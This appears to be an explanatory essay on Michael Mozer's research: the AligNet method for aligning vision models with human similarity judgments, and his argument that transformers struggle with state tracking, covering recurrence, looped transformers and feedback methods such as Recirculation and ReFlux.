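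Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* reports an improvement of up to 93.5%. This is the relative gain for a larger ImageNet classifier, whose score on coarse triplets rose from 35.5% to 68.6%. In the control, which used the unadjusted teacher, the same model reached 57.8%, so about two thirds of its gain didn't require the human judgments. For DINOv2, a model trained without labels, the unadjusted teacher lowered the coarse score from 57.4% to 49.4%, while the adjusted one raised it to 68.6%. Only the versions trained with human data exceeded the level of agreement among people on coarse triplets.

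The Levels photographs and AligNet's training triplets both come from ImageNet, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on unfamiliar kinds of image. An earlier experiment provides a little evidence on this. People arranged pictures of objects on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The correlation between a standard classifier's similarities and people's rose from 0.06 to 0.75 with AligNet, against 0.44 with the unadjusted teacher.

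Participants typically took 2.0 seconds on boundary triplets and about 3.3 seconds on coarse ones, and they were slower on triplets they disagreed about. If a model's uncertainty resembles a person's, its probabilities should be more evenly spread on the triplets that take people longer. The original models showed almost no such relationship on coarse triplets, with correlations of at most 0.18. AligNet raised the correlations to about 0.5 according to the preprint's main text, or nearer 0.4 according to its supplement. Either way, the models had learned something about which choices people find hard without being trained on response times.

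Language training alone did not produce the same agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handles text and images, scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine triplets and 89.9% on boundary triplets. These scores are close to human agreement and better than those of most of the original vision models, but the coarse score is below AligNet's. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

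### Learning from one example and coping with new images

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether aligning a model with human judgments made it worse at other tasks, starting with one-shot classification. They froze each model and trained only a simple classifier on its embeddings, using one labelled example per category. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of four models and ten datasets. DINOv2's accuracy on a set of cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its original value.

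Most of the one-shot gain remained in the control, where the teacher had seen no human judgments. The adjusted teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but the differences were small. So the human data give a consistent benefit, but most of the improvement comes from copying a strong model with well-chosen triplets. Drawing triplets at random gave clearly worse results than using the clusters, while using ImageNet's own labels worked about as well as clustering.

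The models also became more robust. In one set of tests, the categories stay the same but their contents change, so a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every model on all four of these tests. Even the teacher improved when the researchers used it as a student, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from copying a stronger model. But the researchers didn't report the unadjusted-teacher control for these tests, so the contribution of the human data is less certain here.

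They also used ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify but people find easier. AligNet raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points, but from a low base, and the standard ImageNet classifier still got only 15.2% right afterwards. The SigLIP models became slightly worse on blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or nothing on the robustness tests that used variants of ImageNet.

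The ImageNet-A result supports Elsayed and Mozer's suggestion about robustness, but only for difficult photographs. Nobody altered those photographs to fool a particular network, so the result doesn't show that AligNet protects against adversarial perturbations.

### Does a human-like representation mean human-like behaviour?

AligNet belongs to a field that spans psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, proposed a common framework for it. Mozer is not an author of that paper, though six of his eight AligNet co-authors are. The framework divides the research by its aim:

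- Measuring means finding out how similar two systems' representations are. Neuroscientists have done this with monkeys and people looking at the same pictures.
- Bridging means translating two sets of representations into a shared space, for example to combine brain scans from different people.
- Increasing means changing at least one system so that its representations become more like the other's.

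The Levels test is an example of measuring alignment, and AligNet as a whole is an example of increasing it. The paper also cites the bird study among the efficient ways of increasing alignment, since learning a transformation takes far fewer resources than training a network from scratch.

In the same paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that greater representational alignment doesn't always lead to better performance or more human-like behaviour. Object recognition models that perform better also often match human judgments less well. The paper lists the connection between alignment and behaviour among the field's open problems, along with the possible risks of alignment.

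They cite Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, who found a U-shaped relationship between how closely models matched human representations and how well they learned from a few examples. Models that matched people very closely or very poorly did well, while those in between needed much more data. Human-like representations are therefore not necessary for learning quickly, and a partial move towards them might do harm. AligNet's results don't contradict this, because they mostly compare models before and after a large change. Training directly on THINGS produced less alignment and worse one-shot learning than AligNet did, as the U-shape would predict, but overfitting to 1,854 images is a simpler explanation.

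AligNet partly answers the objection. Its models changed in what they could do as well as in how they arranged images. But their odd-one-out "choices" are calculated from their embeddings, so the Levels scores are evidence more about representation than about behavior. The other tests count correct answers, and a model could get more photographs right while still making mistakes on the rest that no person would make.

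The closer match may also be limited to one kind of similarity. AligNet targets the network's final representation, and it had very little effect on judgments of small, distorted image patches. *MAME*, a study that used people's perceptual feedback to probe vision models, found that models and people agreed on high-level image features but differed in low-level processing. AligNet probably doesn't remove much of that difference.

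It is also unclear which people a model should match. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, but AligNet learns a single average. The participants in its Levels dataset were all fluent in English and aged 18 to 50. The framework paper describes a comparison of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, which found that words for numbers and family relationships matched well across languages. Words for natural kinds, such as animals and plants, matched much less, and these are among the things AligNet teaches models to group.

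AligNet also ignores context. It gives each pair one fixed similarity, whereas a person might group a dog with a wolf when thinking about ancestry and with a goldfish when thinking about pets. Attarian and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that context deserved more study. Human judgments also contain errors and contradictions, which a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may be the wrong goal for a technical system, and leave open how to learn from people without learning their mistakes.

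## Arguments from human cognition to network design

AligNet changes what a network learns but not its design. In other work, Mozer has drawn on how people think to argue for how engineers should build networks. Much of this work concerns state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date internal record of a changing situation.

### Holding one bit in memory

A recurrent network seems well suited to state tracking because it carries its internal state from one step to the next:

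s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

Here s_t is the state after step t, x_t is the new input, and f is an update rule that the network learns. In the early 1990s Mozer and others studied a very simple case, the latch problem. The network receives one important bit early in a sequence, then a long run of irrelevant inputs, and must still store the bit at the end.

Training a network to store a bit is hard, even though storing one is easy. Backpropagation has to trace an error at the end of the sequence back to the step when the bit arrived, and each step in between multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the signal to about 0.00003 of its original size, which leaves the network almost nothing to learn from. If it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

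Mozer's focused backpropagation made the calculation simpler by restricting the connections. Each memory unit fed back only to itself:

c_i(t) = d_i c_i(t−1) + g_i(t)

In this formula, g_i(t) is the unit's response to the current input, and d_i is a decay rate that training adjusts. The error signal stays within one unit as it travels back in time, instead of spreading through the network. A unit with d_i = 1 keeps its stored value without decay. But the error signal fades wherever d_i is below 1, and no unit's update can depend on another unit's stored value.

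Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, recall that such limits on training made recurrent networks less appealing in the 1990s. The latch problem also did much to motivate long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997 that uses learned gates to protect stored information. The problem is trivial for transformers, the design behind current language models, because they keep their whole input available and can look the bit up.

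### Separate objects and a shared workspace

Mozer's work with Anirudh Goyal, Yoshua Bengio and others gave the state more structure. Two of the papers ML Anthology lists each start from an idea in psychology.

*Factorizing Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Structured, Dynamical Environments* (2021) uses the distinction between knowing facts and knowing how things work. Two bouncing balls, for example, have different positions and speeds but follow the same rules. An ordinary recurrent network has no built-in way to separate these two kinds of knowledge. The paper's design gives each object its own store for its current state, and all objects share a set of rule networks. At each step, the stores compete for the parts of the input relevant to their objects. Each store then selects the rule that best fits its object's situation, and the rule updates the store's contents. Finally, the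 stores exchange information, since one ball may hit another. Ten objects that follow three kinds of rule need only three sets of rule weights, and an object can switch rules without losing its state.

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2022) draws on the theory that many specialised processes in the mind compete for a small shared space, whose content then becomes available to all of them. In the network, modules compete to write to a few memory slots, which every module then reads. This takes less computation than letting every module communicate with every other. A hundred modules have 9,900 one-way links between them, while a workspace with eight slots needs at most 800 links for writing and 800 for reading. The workspace's small size also forces the network to select what matters, much as Mozer and Sitton had argued for attention.

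Neither design became standard for large language models, and Mozer and colleagues cite neither paper in their 2026 survey of recurrent transformers. But they note that a transformer can spread its state over many embeddings and update the part for each entity separately. Transformers do this without special modules, and it is close to one aim of the 2021 design.

### Why the state moves upwards

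The 2026 paper starts from the view that the brain is a dynamical system whose state changes continually as new input arrives. Mozer and colleagues argue that a transformer's layout makes this kind of updating difficult. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each one through a stack of layers. A layer can use the results of lower layers for the current token and all earlier ones, but it can't use any results from higher layers.

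Suppose the model computes the state after the first token at layer 3. It can then combine that state with the second token no earlier than layer 4, and make the third update no earlier than layer 5. Because each update needs a higher layer than the last, a long enough sequence uses up all the layers. Even before that, the lower layers have to process new tokens without access to the current state.

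Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guessing game in which Gemini 3 Fast had to think of a number from 1 to 100. It said that the number was lower than 60 and lower than 41, then that it was higher than 70. To play properly, the model had to keep track of which numbers were still possible, even if it never chose one. Gemini 3 Thinking picked 42 in its written reasoning, yet answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The second failure fits the argument less well, because the number was already in the text, where the model could have looked it up.

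### The two meanings of "bank"

In another of their examples, Fred takes a fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave advice about footwear for a river bank. When asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely, without acknowledging that it had changed its interpretation.

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, had already studied such errors, mainly in Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B. They proposed that two processes run in parallel through the layers. One uses the mention of a fishing rod to determine what "bank" means, while the other reads the representation of "bank" to answer the question. On this account, errors can occur when the second process reads that representation before the first has resolved the word's meaning.

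Their prompts contained a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod", a mention of a bank, and up to five irrelevant sentences. The model had to answer two yes-or-no questions correctly, one for each meaning of "bank", so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. It did very well without the irrelevant sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as their number increased. The same happened when the cue gave a country a new capital or indicated whether a soldier was a man or a woman.

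To find out when the model reached an answer, Lepori and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favoured "yes" over "no". This measure was similar for correct and incorrect answers until the middle layers, but clearly different by about layer 20. Blocking attention to the cue reduced accuracy only when done in roughly the first half of the layers, so information about "bank" added after that came too late to affect the answer.

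In the most direct test, the researchers copied the representation of "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, which raised accuracy on all three kinds of question. It worked about as well when they held the copy fixed through the layers in between, so the benefit came from having the meaning earlier and not from extra processing. They tried many pairs of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any of them worked, which makes the method look better than it is. But adding random noise helped only slightly, even with 20 attempts at each layer they tested.

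This is good evidence that timing caused many of the errors in these deliberately difficult prompts. Copying isn't yet a practical remedy, because someone would have to know in advance which word to copy and between which layers. Mozer and colleagues also concede that newer and more powerful models make the "bank" mistake much less often. They still see the mistake as evidence of a basic design limitation, but such errors can become rare without the change they recommend.

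### When looking back is enough

Transformers can often avoid step-by-step updating altogether. Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is the clearest example. A recurrent network can keep one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1, so a string of 16 bits takes 16 successive updates. A transformer can combine neighbouring results in pairs instead, with 1 meaning odd and 0 meaning even:

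| Layer | Bits covered by each result | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |

The string has nine 1s, so the answer is odd. Four layers are enough because 2⁴ = 16. Doubling the length of the string adds one layer, so a million bits would take 20 layers.

The argument that each update needs a new layer therefore applies only when the model can't combine several updates into one step. Mozer and colleagues accept this, and cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for a broad class of such problems of length n. But they point out that the proof shows only that a solution exists, and a network may fail to learn it.

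Experiments in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), by another group, support that distinction. The paper's design passes the final state for one token into the upper layers for the next. After training on strings of at most 40 bits, two versions always computed the parity of 256-bit strings correctly, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer did no better than chance. Eight layers should have been enough to combine the bits pairwise, since 2⁸ = 256, so the transformer had apparently not learned a method that worked for longer strings.

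The contrast was similar on a harder task, following swaps among five items. On sequences eight times as long as those in training, the recurrent design reached 97% accuracy and the transformer less than 1%. These were small models on artificial tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how often large language models fail for this reason in ordinary use.

MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* describes research that supports the opposite approach. Belinda Li and her co-authors found that language models track changes by combining steps in groups. Li suggested that designers might work with these methods instead of making models draw inferences in a human-like sequence, and proposed adding layers while the model reasons. Mozer and colleagues cite the same research as a clever solution to a problem of limited length. The disagreement is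 partly about how long the sequences will be. Extra layers help a great deal when updates combine as easily as they do for parity, but they can't support any kind of tracking indefinitely.

### Written reasoning as a workaround

Language models can already return a result to their lower layers by writing it down. The text a model produces becomes part of its input, so something it worked out at layer 30 can be available at layer 1 for the next token. Mozer and colleagues agree that this chain of thought lets transformers solve problems they otherwise couldn't.

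They nevertheless call it an "inefficient workaround" because it can waste computation and fill the limited space for input with routine notes, and because it differs from human thought. People work out the meaning of "bank" without noticing. Talking yourself through a calculus problem is reasonable, but it would be odd to keep reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related.

The comparison with people shows that a mind can do such updating silently, but it does not show that silent updating would be more efficient in a machine. Recurrence can make training less efficient. An ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once because no layer depends on the output of a higher one. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that a model able to track any state indefinitely must give up some of this parallel processing during training. They report no measurements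 comparing this loss of efficiency with the computation that written reasoning requires.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that long reasoning in a transformer has to pass through text that people can monitor. Reasoning that moved into hidden activity would be harder to oversee, an objection that Mozer and colleagues do not discuss.

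### Sending deeper results back

The most popular kind of recurrence in transformers runs the same layers several times for each token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reported that OpenAI used it for part of Astra. Mozer and colleagues argue that this looping doesn't solve their problem. It makes the stack taller, but the state still moves up with every token.

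*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found a related weakness within a single token. In the model it tested, the answer's median rank among the possible outputs was 11 up to the seventh pass through the loop. When the researchers cut off the original input at the eighth pass, the rank fell immediately to 2,749 and then to chance. The loop was mostly recomputing the answer from the input rather than storing it.

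Mozer and colleagues want a signal from deep layers to shallow ones as the model moves through the text. Mozer, Siddiqui, Liu and two others followed the argument with Recirculation (2026), a method that adds such a signal to an existing language model without retraining it. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, give the rule as

new z_d = β z_d + α z_s

where z_d is the representation at a shallow layer and z_s is the one at a deeper layer, rescaled to the same size. The numbers α and β set how much of each to use. In one setting for a small Gemma model, the signal goes from layer 11 back to layer 4, with α = 0.25 and β = 0.9.

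Ye and colleagues compared Recirculation with their own method, ReFlux. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, averaged over ten collections of text. It also gives average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: Recirculation | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: Recirculation | Accuracy: ReFlux |
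|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 20.1 | 18.3 | 40.5% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 17.2 | 15.4 | 58.3% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 12.3 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 70.0% |

Recirculation made the models better at predicting text but hardly changed their accuracy. Even on two tests that require combining facts from different passages, it added only 0.1 or 0.2 points. It also nearly doubled the running time in this set-up. Ye and colleagues had an interest in showing their own method was better, and none of the tests measured state tracking directly. Still, the findings give little support to the hope that feeding back deeper results would by itself improve reasoning.

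ReFlux did better partly because it feeds back only the difference between the deep and shallow representations, z_s − z_d, which is what the layers in between have added. A small trained network chooses which layers to connect. ReFlux raised accuracy by 4.1 to 5.1 points on the two tests that require combining facts. When the researchers kept this small network but fed back the whole deep representation, accuracy on two sets of science questions stayed close to the original model's. So deeper results can help shallower layers, as Mozer and colleagues argue, but the benefit depends heavily on what the network feeds back.

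A second version of ReFlux passes the difference on to the next token, which is closer to the state tracking that Mozer and colleagues describe. It kept most of the gains and added only 2% to 8% to the running time. In *T2MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues built a similar connection between tokens into the model and trained it from the start. Their models consistently did better than transformers of the same size at predicting text and at reasoning that combines several facts.

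To keep training efficient, Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence later. They also suggest updating the state only once per group of tokens, or once per sentence. In the *Recurrent Looped Transformer* experiments, the effect of less frequent updates on accuracy depended on the task. With one update for every four tokens, accuracy was still 99% on 64-bit parity but fell from 100% to 20% on a sequence of 64 swaps.
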